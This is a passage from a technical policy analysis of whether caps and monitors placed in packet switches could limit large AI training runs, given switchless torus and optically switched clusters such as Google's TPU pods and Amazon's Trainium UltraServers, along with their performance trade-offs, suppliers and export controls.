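| Throttle at the edge of the group | Works | Fails if the group is the whole pod | Works between pods, with a smaller margin |
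| Monitor in the switch chip | Covers traffic between UltraServers | Has no traffic to record | Covers traffic between pods |

A cap in the scale-up packet switches suits Nvidia's racks, but a Trainium2 UltraServer has no such switches. That gap matters little because the UltraServer has fewer chips than an Nvidia rack. TPU pods also lack these switches, which leaves thousands of chips per pod uncapped. If the rule also covered optical circuit switches, it would have to limit which blocks may be joined, since those switches can only connect a fibre or leave it disconnected. A cap in Nvidia's switches also depends on operators having no substitute, but developers who can rent TPUs already have an alternative.

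**A cap in the scale-out switches** works against Trainium2 because the cap's assumptions about traffic and group size all hold. The assumption about size fails for a single TPU pod, and it could also fail for a larger fixed torus. Google's TPU v3 pod connected 1,024 chips without optical switches. A torus of that size with chips as fast as the TPU 8t could do 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 8-bit precision, twice the EU threshold.

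In a mixed network, the cap limits runs that need several pods but not runs that fit inside one. A government that used it would in effect be limiting runs to what a single pod can do. That might be enough for an agreement meant to stop runs much larger than today's, but not for one meant to stop every run above 10²⁶ operations.

**A throttle at the edge of the capped group** depends on where the regulator draws the edge. A group that includes the whole pod is too large. An edge around 128 chips in the middle of a pod crosses 160 direct links, and each would need a device that can read and delay packets at full speed. It would be simpler to disconnect those links, so that the group could reach other chips only through its servers' ordinary network connections, where a throttle would work as intended.

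A throttle between whole pods would have to allow more traffic than one between racks, because a pod that serves users needs far more bandwidth than a rack does. Lucid chose its cap of 1 gigabit a second for one rack. At that rate, sending the gradient of a model with 60 trillion parameters once would take 11 days, since the gradient takes up 120 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A higher cap for pods would shorten that time.

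The gap between the bandwidth needed for inference and that needed for training shrinks as the group of chips grows. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 H100s needs 85 kilobytes a second for inference. A determined developer, using every trick they allow for, would need 13 megabytes a second for training, about 150 times as much, which leaves plenty of room for a cap in between. A group of 9,600 such chips would serve 75 times as many users, so its inference would need about 6.4 megabytes a second. The gradient would stay the same size, because it depends on the model, not the number of chips. If each training step took as long as before, training would still need 13 megabytes a second, only twice as much as inference, so a regulator could hardly set a cap that allowed inference but prevented training.

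Large groups also weaken Lucid's answer to low-communication training, because a TPU pod can hold the complete copy of the model that DiLoCo needs.

Cankaya's tapswitch is a monitor built into the switch chip. In a torus, the nearest equivalent to the switch chip is the on-chip router, so Google or Amazon would have to build the monitor into the AI chip. A monitor in the packet switches between pods or UltraServers would record gradients, which would show that several groups of chips were training one model together, but it would provide no evidence about a run that stayed inside one pod.

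### A rule that counts chips

Scher and Thiergart's capped group has 128 chips and Lucid's has 72. One could reply that if the law allows only about 100 chips to communicate at full speed, a pod of 9,600 chips is illegal whether or not it contains packet switches. On this view, Google's pods escape only a carelessly written rule, such as one that treats every scale-up network as one group.

The reply is right about the law, and an operator could comply without new chips. Disconnecting the 96 outgoing fibres from one of Google's 64-chip blocks would make it a capped group of about the right size. Sixty-four TPU 8t chips have 13.8 terabytes of fast memory, close to the 13.5 terabytes in Lucid's GB200 rack, so they could serve a model of about the same size. The block alone would need about 20 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 8 bits.

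Enforcement is harder, because inspectors cannot tell from a throttle on the scale-out network whether the blocks are also connected to each other. They have to inspect the cabling, and a TPU 8t pod fills 300 racks, according to ServeTheHome, and needs thousands of fibres between them. Checking the settings of the optical switches once would not be enough, because software can rejoin the blocks within seconds, whereas somebody has to go into the building to reconnect fibres that are unplugged or missing.

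A limit of 100 chips would also affect legitimate users. Google designed the TPU 8i mainly for running finished models, and its pods have up to 1,152 chips because mixture-of-experts models send so much data between chips. Operators would ask regulators to exempt such inference pods. But Vahdat notes that both of Google's new chips can run many kinds of work. With 1,024 active chips, a TPU 8i pod has a 4-bit peak of about 10 exaflops. If it sustained 40% of that peak in training, it could do 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is less than a third of California's threshold but more than three times the EU's.

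## What a cluster loses without packet switches

A limit on packet switches deters a developer only if doing without the switches is worse for the developer than obeying the limit. Of the limits described earlier, Scher and Thiergart's cap would make a determined developer's run about 100 times slower, and Lucid Computing's would make its example run at least 350 times slower. A network without packet switches loses much less performance. It loses almost none on a ring all-reduce, in which chips send data only to their neighbours. It loses the most on all-to-all traffic, which mixture-of-experts models depend on.

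### Why mixture-of-experts models need all-to-all traffic

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few of the model's sub-networks, called experts. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for any one token. Its router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and one more expert handles every token.

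With the experts spread over many chips, each layer that contains them works in three steps, according to *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026):

1. Dispatch: each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts.
2. The experts process the tokens they receive.
3. Combine: the results return to the chips the tokens came from, which add them up.

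If 64 chips shared Ergo's 256 experts, each chip would hold four, and a single token might have to go to eight different chips. Each chip handles many tokens at once, and the experts those tokens need can be on any chip, so every chip sends data to almost every other. Dispatch and combine are therefore both all-to-all operations, and the model repeats them in every mixture-of-experts layer.

Engineers can't keep this traffic between neighbours, as they do in a ring all-reduce, because the chips that need to exchange data change from token to token. The problem affects much of the industry. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) notes that many leading models now have hundreds of experts.

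### The bound

A short calculation gives the minimum time for an all-to-all on a torus. In a torus of N chips whose longest side has L chips, each chip sends V bytes, divided equally among all the chips, and each link carries b bytes a second in each direction. A cut across the longest side divides the torus into two equal halves.

Each half has N/2 chips, and half of their data is meant for the other half. The amount that has to cross the cut in each direction is

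N/2 × V/2 = NV/4

Every row of L chips along the longest side is a ring, and the cut goes through each ring in two places. There are N/L such rings, so the cut goes through 2N/L links. Together they carry 2Nb/L bytes a second in each direction. The all-to-all therefore takes at least

(NV/4) ÷ (2Nb/L) = VL / 8b

The number of chips cancels out, and only the longest side matters.

An ideal packet switch would let each chip send to any other through all six of its links at full speed. The time would then be

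V / 6b

so the torus takes at least 6L/8, or 0.75 × L, times as long as the switch.

The next table applies these formulas to chips that each send 1 gigabyte over links of 100 gigabytes a second.

| Torus | Chips | Longest side | Torus, at least | Ideal switch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×4 | 64 | 4 | 5 ms | 1.7 ms | 3 |
| 8×8×8 | 512 | 8 | 10 ms | 1.7 ms | 6 |
| 8×8×16 | 1,024 | 16 | 20 ms | 1.7 ms | 12 |
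| 16×16×16 | 4,096 | 16 | 20 ms | 1.7 ms | 12 |
| 20×20×24 | 9,600 | 24 | 30 ms | 1.7 ms | 18 |

The last row is one possible shape for a full TPU 8t pod.

The torus is slower because each byte uses capacity on every link it crosses. On a ring of 16 chips, two chips are four hops apart on average, so the average byte uses capacity on four links in that dimension alone. Amir and colleagues call this loss a "bandwidth tax".

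The bound assumes that all links are equally fast, that every row closes into a ring, and that the chips send equal amounts to each other. It also assumes that the routes spread the load perfectly and that forwarding a packet takes no time. A real torus does worse whenever one of these assumptions fails. In Amazon's Trainium2 UltraServer, for example, the links in the third dimension run at half the speed of the others, so the same calculation gives a ratio of 5 instead of 3. Real switched networks also do worse than the ideal switch used in the comparison, because of congestion.

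### Why real jobs lose less

Expert traffic rarely has to cross a whole pod. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) notes that on Google's TPU v4, fewer than 100 chips generally take part in any one operation that sends this traffic. A developer can place these chips close together, in a block whose longest side is short.

They also calculate how different layouts would affect DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. In their example, 64 chips share the experts. Each chip sends 28 megabytes to each of the other 63, about 1.8 gigabytes in all, over links that carry 50 gigabytes a second.

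| Layout of the 64 chips | Time for one all-to-all |
|---|---|
| One ring of 64 | 282 ms |
| 8×8 patch inside a larger torus | 184 ms |
| 4×4×4 torus block | 17.6 ms |
| Packet switches, one link per chip | 35 ms |

The same chips with the same links can thus be eight times slower than the switched network or twice as fast, depending on their layout. The block is faster partly because McClure and colleagues give each chip six links in the torus but only one in the switched network. If the switched network had the bandwidth of all six links, it would need about 6 milliseconds, a third of the block's time, as the bound predicts.

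A compact layout for one group of chips can slow exchanges in other groups, because the same chips belong to those groups too. In the mixed network that produced the 17.6 milliseconds, where packet switches join the torus blocks, the time for another exchange rose from 36 to 114 milliseconds. A switched network largely avoids this trade-off, since its speed hardly depends on where the chips are. McClure and colleagues conclude that a switched network is probably the better choice for most training.

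McClure and colleagues calculate that an all-reduce for another large model would take 4.83 seconds on the torus and 1.12 seconds with packet switches. This part of their case is weaker than it looks because they assume that every step sends the whole gradient. The ring method described earlier sends it in pieces, and by the textbook's formula it would sum the same 7.2 gigabytes on the same torus links in about 0.14 seconds. They mention that splitting the gradient can be more efficient, but leave it out of their all-reduce comparison.

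All-to-all is also only part of the work. If it takes up a share s of each training step on a switched cluster, and takes r times as long on a torus, then the whole step takes

1 + s(r − 1)

times as long. Suppose the share is 5%. A run that takes 60 days with packet switches would take 66 days if the experts stayed within 4×4×4 blocks (r = 3), and 93 days if they were spread over an 8×8×16 torus (r = 12). Even a model that spent half its time on all-to-all traffic would train only 6.5 times slower on that larger torus. Chips can also compute while data is on its way, which hides some of the delay.

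The penalty can still be serious on real machines. In Norrie and colleagues' tests on TPU v3, the two programs that scaled poorly both depended on all-to-all traffic. But they ran on a 32×32 torus, whose sides are much longer than those of a 3D torus with the same number of chips.

A developer who faced a hundredfold slowdown would have a strong reason to move to a torus. A throttle that made training only 20% slower might not be worth avoiding, because many developers would lose about as much by giving up their switches.

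### Amazon added switches

Amazon sells its UltraServer both with and without packet switches. The Trainium2 version is a torus, while its successor, the Trainium3 version, uses a switch called NeuronSwitch-v1. The newer version has either 64 chips in four servers or 144 chips in 36 servers. In the larger one, one layer of switches connects the chips within each server, and a second layer connects the servers. AWS says the workloads that benefit most are mixture-of-experts models and generating text one token at a time.

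Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) agree with that explanation in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*. They add that, for the newest mixture-of-experts models, the switched version gives more performance per dollar as well as higher performance overall. Amazon planned to use three different switches over the life of Trainium3. It would start with a 20-port switch, because larger ones were scarce, and end with a faster type built for AI chips. A rule that named particular switch models would soon be out of date.

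The switches also make repairs easier. Some of the racks have five switch trays where four would be enough, so that technicians can replace one while the chips keep working.

Trainium3's switched racks give regulators back a place to put a cap or a monitor inside the scale-up network. But Patel and colleagues report that Amazon would also offer the chip in the old torus racks, although they expected most customers to get the switched ones. A customer who wanted to avoid a rule on switches could then ask for the same chip in a torus rack.

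Neither version is large enough for a frontier training run. The 144-chip UltraServer has a peak of 0.36 exaflops at 8 bits. At 40% of that speed, it would take about 22 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs have to use the scale-out network, where Amazon already used packet switches with Trainium2.

### Google shortened the routes

Google responded to the same traffic without adding packet switches. It kept the torus for the TPU 8t and changed the layout only for the TPU 8i, which mainly serves finished models.

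Gupta and Mugazambi explain the choice by the number of hops, since the longest route is 7 hops in Boardfly, the layout of the TPU 8i, compared with 16 in an 8×8×16 torus. Google says this improves latency, the time a message takes to arrive, by up to 50% in workloads with heavy communication.

Latency matters especially when a model answers users. It generates one token after another, and each token requires a round of small messages between chips. Small messages take up little bandwidth, so most of their travel time is the fixed delay at each hop. If a hop takes about a microsecond, the longest trip falls from 16 microseconds to 7. In training, chips send much more data at once, so bandwidth matters more.

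Boardfly improves bandwidth as well. Krause's count of the optical ports implies one direct link between each pair of groups. A group has 32 chips, which together send 32V bytes in an all-to-all, and 1/36 of this goes to each of the 36 groups. If all links are equally fast and every packet takes the direct route, the exchange needs at least

32V / 36b ≈ 0.89 V/b

The bound for the 8×8×16 torus is 2 V/b, so Boardfly can be a little more than twice as fast. An ideal switch with six links per chip would still be about five times faster than Boardfly.

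TPU 8t pods are too large for Boardfly's short routes. Google instead doubled the bandwidth between chips over the previous generation, which halves the time an all-to-all takes on a torus of the same shape. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the torus as highly efficient for the traffic between neighbours typical of dense models, which have no separate experts.

Both of Google's chips still forward packets themselves, and optical circuit switches connect the larger groups. A rule that covers only packet switches would therefore apply inside a switched Trainium3 UltraServer but not inside a TPU 8i pod, even though Amazon and Google were trying to speed up the same kind of traffic.

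### Optical designs in simulation

Google's and Amazon's networks are in commercial use. Researchers have proposed other ways to reduce the penalty with optical switches, but the evidence for them comes from calculations, simulations and small test setups.

Amir and colleagues compared their ACOS design, which uses many small optical switches, with a fixed 3D torus and with an ideal packet-switched network. They gave each simulated GPU a total bandwidth of 800 gigabits a second in all three networks. The switches in ACOS took 8 milliseconds to change.

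On 64 GPUs, two dense Llama 3 models trained as fast on ACOS as on the packet switches. The torus was slower for every model tested. It divides each GPU's bandwidth among three dimensions, and each operation in these jobs used only one dimension. ACOS can give all a GPU's bandwidth to whichever operation is running.

Mixture-of-experts models lost more speed. For their traffic, ACOS uses an expander, a network in which each GPU has links to a few partners chosen largely at random. Any two GPUs are only a few hops apart, but packets still have to pass through other GPUs. In a test with Qwen-2, a model that sends each token to 8 experts spread over 16 GPUs, direct links between all 16 were 17.7% faster than the expander and matched the speed of packet switches. With more bandwidth per GPU, the loss for Qwen-2 fell to 7%. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger model simulated on 1,024 GPUs, lost little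 at 800 gigabits a second and nothing at higher bandwidths.

ACOS would also be cheaper. Amir and colleagues estimate that even its most expensive version costs 27% less than packet switches for about 4,000 GPUs, and 19% less for about 32,000. These figures leave out cables and network cards.

The speed of ACOS depends on changing the network during a training step. Its simulated delay of 8 milliseconds excludes the time the link needs to restart afterwards. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Traffic Matrix*, put that restart at several seconds, about as long as a whole training step, and consider such changes impractical with current equipment. Amir and colleagues acknowledge the problem but cite an experiment in which transceivers recovered within microseconds. Nobody has shown this in the newest transceivers.

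Ye and colleagues instead keep the optical paths fixed throughout each step. Their software, DELTA, uses the order of calculations and messages in the training job to decide how many paths each pair of pods needs. It prioritizes messages that would delay the whole job and lets others wait. In simulations, it cut communication time by up to 17.5% compared with earlier methods, which use only the total traffic between pods.

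They also measured how much longer the chips had to wait for data from other pods than they would with ideal packet switches:

| Simulated model | GPUs | 400 gigabits a second per GPU | The same, with spare ports from another job | 1,600 gigabits a second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-177B | 384 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 | 46.5% | 20.4% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B | 256 | 24.3% | 2.8% | 0% |

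These percentages apply only to the time spent waiting for other pods, so the effect on the whole training run would be smaller. Mixtral and DeepSeek are mixture-of-experts models, but their expert traffic stays inside the pods, which have ordinary packet switches. DELTA therefore shows that optical switches can replace the upper layer of a switched network with little slowdown, but it does not test all-to-all traffic over optical switches. A cap in the remaining packet switches would still work.

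*Flux* (Troch, Lahmer and colleagues, 2026) tries to hide the delay when optical switches change paths by planning each change for a time when the GPUs are busy computing. It also reuses existing paths where it can. In the best case, training steps were more than ten times faster than with methods that change paths on a fixed schedule, although one of those methods was competitive when the switches changed very quickly. The simulations covered only eight GPUs and up to 16 layers of a small Llama model, with delays of at most a millisecond. They did not include packet switches, so they show how much good planning can help an optical network but not how close it comes to a switched one. Flux cannot yet handle mixture-of-experts models, because it requires all messages to be known in advance and those models' traffic depends on the router.

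*Minimizing Optical Circuit Reconfigurations for Concurrent Collectives* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses all-to-all traffic. Many groups of chips often perform an all-to-all at the same time, and each chip can exchange data with its partners in any order. In the paper's smallest example, four groups each go through three connection patterns. The optical switches have to change twice if all the groups follow the same order, but only once if the groups follow different orders that let the first two rounds share the same optical paths.

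With 64 groups spread over 64 racks, this method reduced the number of changes from 62 to 3. At 10 milliseconds per change, the total interruption would fall from 620 milliseconds to 30. In simulated training based on eight real models, steps became up to about 34% shorter. Three changes would still be too many if each took several seconds.

Cheaper networks can also give up almost all support for all-to-all traffic. The ring design in Shou and colleagues' *InfiniteHBD* (2025) would cost 31% as much as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters*. Shou and colleagues simulated the design using real failure records from a cluster of about 3,000 GPUs and found that it kept nearly as many GPUs in use as an ideal network would. But Amir and colleagues point out that a design made for rings does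 not support expert traffic. On a ring of 64 chips, an all-to-all would take at least 16 times as long as on an ideal switch with the same two links per chip. The savings are therefore most useful to developers who train dense models or keep each group of experts very small.

### Trainium4 and Nvidia's next racks

Amazon plans to launch its next chip, Trainium4, in the second half of 2027. It expects the chip to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). One scale-up network will connect up to 1,152 of these chips, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's annual conference. That is eight times as many as in the largest Trainium3 UltraServer, and each chip will have twice the bandwidth.

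The available details suggest that packet switches will join all 1,152 chips, although these numbers do not prove it. Amazon is designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, which NVIDIA describes as a way for other companies to build racks around NVIDIA's scale-up technology. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues expected two versions of the chip, one for UALink and a later one for NVLink. UALink is also the standard used by the last of the three switches planned for Trainium3.

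If Amazon does use packet switches, a cap inside the scale-up network could apply to them. A cap that applied only between scale-up networks would be much weaker than it is for Trainium3. If the tenfold gain applies to the arithmetic used in training, 1,152 chips would have a peak of about 29 exaflops, two-thirds that of an Ironwood pod. In 90 days at 40% of that speed, they could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold.

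Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks stay smaller, with a scale-up network that Patel and colleagues describe as fixed at 72 GPU packages, the same number as in the previous generation. They note that Amazon's Trainium4 could use active copper cables to extend NVLink, Nvidia's connection technology, across several racks, so Amazon may have the largest NVLink group.

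## Who can build such a cluster

Many developers could accept the loss of speed from giving up packet switches, but few could build the network that replaces the switches. The hardest part to get is the AI chip, which has to forward the data itself.

### The parts

A switchless cluster of thousands of chips needs several fast links on each chip, and an on-chip router if messages must travel beyond nearest neighbours. Copper cables are enough for a few racks. A larger cluster also needs optical fibre with a transceiver at each end, and an operator who wants to change how the chips are connected without moving cables needs optical circuit switches. Somebody also has to write software that computes routes, assigns chips to jobs and keeps the cluster running when parts fail.

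| Part | Where an operator can get it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with direct links and an on-chip router | The company that designs it, such as Google, Amazon or Huawei | Chips can send directly only to their neighbours |
| Fibre and transceivers | Many suppliers | The cluster is limited to a few racks |
| Optical circuit switches | A few suppliers; Google designs its own | The wiring is fixed and failures are harder to work around |
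| Software for routing, scheduling and repair | The chip's designer, or years of work | Large jobs fail too often to be useful |

An operator could do without optical circuit switches more easily than any other part. Google ran TPU v3 pods of 1,024 chips without them, and Liu and colleagues estimated that fixed cables would have made a TPU v4 pod slightly cheaper. A shortage of these switches would make large pods less reliable and harder to share among users, but it wouldn't stop a determined company from building one.

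They are also hard to make well. Patel (2023), in *Google OCS Apollo*, reports that each mirror array in Google's Palomar switch has 176 mirrors but uses only 136, which leaves room for manufacturing faults. Patel also estimates that an optical circuit switch costs about 3.5 times as much up front as a packet switch, if Google keeps it through three generations of network equipment. The investment pays off over time because mirrors reflect light at any data rate, so the switch can stay when the equipment around it gets faster. That suits a company that plans its data centres many years ahead better than one that needs a single cluster soon.

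### Companies that design their own chips

Google routinely builds pods without packet switches inside them, but about four years passed between its first torus of TPUs and its first optically switched pods.

Amazon could also build switchless clusters, as it did with Trainium2. It has since moved to switched racks, but going back would be fairly easy, since it planned to keep offering Trainium3 in the old torus racks. Building a group as large as Google's would be much harder because Amazon would need optical links between racks and a way to keep a single broken chip from stopping the whole torus.

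Huawei has the chips and routing software for direct links, but its UB-Mesh design uses those links only within a rack, so a larger group without switches would require a different network.

Other companies, including Microsoft and Meta, also design AI chips. They would have to plan for a torus well in advance, because engineers fix the number of links when they design the chip. For a company with an experienced chip team, the delay might be one generation of chips. A company without such a team would first have to build one, and would probably find it quicker to rent TPUs.

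### Renting and buying TPUs

Customers who rent TPUs from Google Cloud get a switchless network without building one, up to the size of pod that Google will rent to one customer. They cannot rewire the pod themselves, but they have little reason to, since Google's software arranges the chips in the shape they request. Google has a record of how many chips each customer has joined together.

Some of these customers are leading AI developers. In October 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors it was excited to work with Anthropic on 1 million TPUs, according to TipRanks' *Alphabet says seeing AI deliver real results across the company*. If all were Ironwood chips, they would fill about 108 pods.

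Google has since begun to sell the hardware as well. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that Google would deliver TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers". He said capital-markets firms and, in certain cases, frontier AI labs had asked for this.

The first systems reached customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Alphabet goes cash flow negative for the first time* reports. Alphabet expects the vast majority of the revenue from these agreements in 2027. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10 billion at the end of June 2026, partly because it was holding TPU hardware for later delivery.

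By the third quarter, TPU system sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Google Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian, said customers buy a complete system that includes chips, storage, networking, system software and compilers. Buyers therefore get the parts that would be hardest to develop on their own.

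IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* names Anthropic as one of the direct buyers. It also describes a third route, a cloud computing joint venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone.

How much these sales matter for a compute limit depends on how many chips each buyer can connect. A trading firm probably needs far less than a full pod, while an AI developer might want several. If the buyer also runs the software that sets the optical switches, the buyer has the map of which chips are connected, and a regulator can no longer get it from Google alone. Google would still know who bought the systems and how large they were when shipped.

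### Buyers of merchant GPUs

Most other companies buy or rent merchant GPUs, which are chips that a maker such as Nvidia sells on the open market. In Nvidia's current racks, the fast NVLink connections run from each GPU to Nvidia's own switch chips. A customer can't simply rearrange these connections into a large torus, because Nvidia designs the links, the software that controls them and the switches.

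GPUs do not always need switches. Nvidia's first NVLink servers, from 2016, joined eight GPUs by direct links, and AMD's MI300X servers connect each of eight GPUs directly to the other seven. But a large training run needs far more than eight GPUs, so data has to leave the server through ordinary network cards.

Network cards from Nvidia and Broadcom offer another way to build without packet switches. They can split an 800-gigabit connection into eight 100-gigabit ports, so one GPU can link directly to eight others. Amir and colleagues base their ACOS design on these cards and on optical switches already on the market. With eight links per GPU, a suitable layout can put up to 57 GPUs within two hops of each other, and more than 1,100 within four. An 8×8×16 torus, with about as many chips as the larger layout, needs up to 16 hops.

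Network cards are much slower than NVLink, but gradients don't need NVLink speeds. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips share one copy of Llama 3.1 405B and its 810-gigabyte gradient, so each chip holds about

810 / 128 ≈ 6.3 gigabytes

of it. In a ring all-reduce with the matching chips in other groups, each chip sends at most twice that amount, 12.7 gigabytes. An 800-gigabit card sends 100 gigabytes a second, so this takes about 0.13 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for the whole training step. A ring also needs no on-chip router.

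Merchant hardware therefore has enough bandwidth. Reliability is a bigger obstacle, because the operator would have to write the software that repairs the rings after a failure. The builder also has to choose the layouts in advance and can't easily change them later. Light weakens at every optical switch, which limits how many small switches one path can cross unless the operator buys stronger transceivers. Amir and colleagues estimate that a small cluster could cost up to 70% less than one with packet switches, but only if the buyer accepts less flexibility and less protection against failures.

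ACOS is still at the simulation stage, so a switchless cluster of merchant GPUs remains a research project. A company with strong network engineers could probably build one, but it would have little reason to while it can freely buy packet switches and rent TPUs.

### The supply of optical circuit switches

Google is the largest known user of optical circuit switches and designs its own. If an Ironwood pod uses 48 switches, as a TPU v4 pod does, the 108 pods in the Anthropic example would need about 5,200 switches.

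Other operators have to buy optical circuit switches, and the market for them is new. In November 2025 Lumentum, an American maker of lasers and other optical parts, still described the switches as a source of future growth that had not yet contributed meaningfully to its revenue. One quarter later it had a backlog of "well beyond $400 million" in orders for them, according to a company statement republished by 01net.

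Deliveries have lagged behind orders. Pulse 2.0's *Lumentum Cloud Transceiver Revenue Jumps More Than 173%*, which covers the company's results for the financial year that ended in mid-2026, puts the added revenue from optical circuit switches at just over $90 million, less than a quarter of the earlier backlog. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reported in November that demand for the switches was accelerating and that Lumentum's optoelectronic capacity was effectively sold out. Optoelectronic parts include the lasers that transceivers depend on, so a new builder might have as much trouble getting transceivers as getting switches.

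Lumentum's competitors in optical circuit switches include Coherent, another American optics company, and HUBER+SUHNER of Switzerland, which owns the British maker Polatis. Huawei has developed optical switches for data centres in China. According to Patel, Huawei also used the outside vendor that Google relied on before Palomar, though for a different purpose. China would therefore probably not depend on American suppliers for long.

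Cankaya also calls the supply of optical circuit switches a potential bottleneck, but for inspectors rather than cluster builders. In Cankaya's design for monitoring the scale-out network, an optical switch picks one of 256 fibres at random for inspection. Each group of 256 GPUs would need one switch, so a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would need about 780. Cankaya estimates that each would cost $10,000 to $15,000, based on a smaller Agiltron model that sells for about $5,000.

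These devices connect many fibres to a single output, which is simpler than connecting any input to any output, as Palomar does. Inspectors and pod builders would therefore not always compete for the same product, though they might compete for the same components. Cankaya adds that market forecasts have recently risen, which suggests production may grow with demand.

The smallest optical switches are already cheap. Those in Amir and colleagues' 16-GPU cluster cost roughly $26 each. If a government tried to restrict optical switching by monitoring sales, it would be able to track large switches much more easily than small parts like these, which have many uses in ordinary communications networks.

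### What export controls cover

In an October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 3A090 to the US export control list. The entry covered a chip only if it met both a bandwidth and a speed threshold. Its connections to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800.

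Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with connections of 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia then produced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed but connections of 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 fell outside the rule because of its slower connections, but it remained useful for large training runs because a ring all-reduce takes only 1.5 times as long on it.

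In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on connection bandwidth. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself, and a chip with a score as low as 1,600 could also qualify if it had enough computing power per square millimetre. Trainium2 scores about 10,700 and the TPU 8t about 50,400, so both are far above the 4,800 threshold. Since the change, the choice between a torus and a switched rack has not affected whether a chip needs an export licence.

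Neither rule created an entry for optical circuit switches. An older entry, 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external connections faster than 2 gigabytes a second per link, but excludes passive interconnection equipment. A plain fibre is clearly passive. An optical circuit switch is harder to classify because it leaves the signal unchanged but has moving mirrors and control electronics. A manufacturer could also argue that a switch sold to telephone companies was not specially designed for joining computers.

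The 2022 rule could still apply to these switches because of how they are used. It requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even one not on the control list, if the exporter knows it is for a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, or 100 quadrillion on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). About 3,000 H100s would reach the 32-bit figure if they fitted in that space. The rule covers American switches bought for a large Chinese AI cluster, but it depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer, and it does not restrict what Huawei makes for itself.

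Export controls therefore make it harder for some countries to buy a switchless cluster, but they don't limit how large a pod Google can build or rent out in the United States.

### Few companies, but leading ones

Some of these facts are reassuring for a regulator. Google is the only company known to have joined thousands of AI chips without packet switches, and its pods are too large to hide easily. Since customers buy or rent TPUs through Google and its partners, a government could ask a few companies for records instead of tracking every sale of network equipment.

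But the same companies are at the front of AI development. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both TPUs and Trainium2. A rule that missed only a few obscure clusters might be good enough, but a cap based on packet switches would miss the pods of Google, a leading developer that also supplies another. Companies that use Nvidia's racks would have to obey a cap that Google could avoid inside its pods, so Nvidia and its customers would have good grounds to object.

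A switch-based limit cannot cap traffic in a TPU pod that has no packet switches, even if the regulator knows where every pod is. The small number of companies that can build such clusters would be more helpful for a rule that required Google to report or restrict how many chips it connects.

That number could also grow. No cap exists today, so nobody has to avoid packet switches to escape one. A strict cap would give developers a reason to rent or buy TPUs, and chip designers a reason to offer direct links. Even without that incentive, Google's TPU system sales went from the first deliveries to a meaningful part of its cloud growth within two quarters.

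An international agreement would face a further problem because the few companies able to build such clusters are in the countries whose compliance is in question. The United States could inspect Google's pods under its own laws, but it would need China's consent to inspect Huawei's clusters, and China would need American consent to inspect Google's.

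## Limits that do not need a packet switch

A government could still check or limit how many chips work together in a cluster without packet switches. In one of Google's pods, the software that controls the optical switches could enforce a cap, and so could the AI chips. Inspectors could also examine the cables, or install taps that copy some of the traffic. Amazon's Trainium2 UltraServer has no optical switches, so a government could use only the chips, the cables and the taps.

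### The record of cross-connects

Google's Pod Manager software sets up the optical paths between 64-chip blocks and keeps a record of the current cross-connects. A regulator could use this record to work out which blocks can exchange data at full speed, though none of the proposals described earlier uses it.

According to Zu and colleagues, the Pod Manager labels each of a block's 96 optical links with the block's number, the link's dimension (x, y or z), its position on the face of the block, and whether it counts as "in" or "out". Every cross-connect joins an "out" link to an "in" link with the same dimension and position.

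Anyone with these labels can find the size of a job with a simple search. The search starts a list with one block, adds every block that its cross-connects lead to, does the same for each block added, and stops when no new ones appear. The listed blocks form a connected group. Data can travel between any two of them, through others if necessary, but cannot reach blocks outside the group over the pod's fast network.

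For example, the 512-chip job from the section on optical switches uses eight blocks in a 2×2×2 arrangement. Each block has three coordinates, each 0 or 1, and the search starts at (0, 0, 0).

1. The cross-connects of (0, 0, 0) lead to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
2. The cross-connects of those three blocks add (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).
3. The next round adds (1, 1, 1).
4. All the cross-connects of (1, 1, 1) lead back to blocks already on the list, so the search ends.

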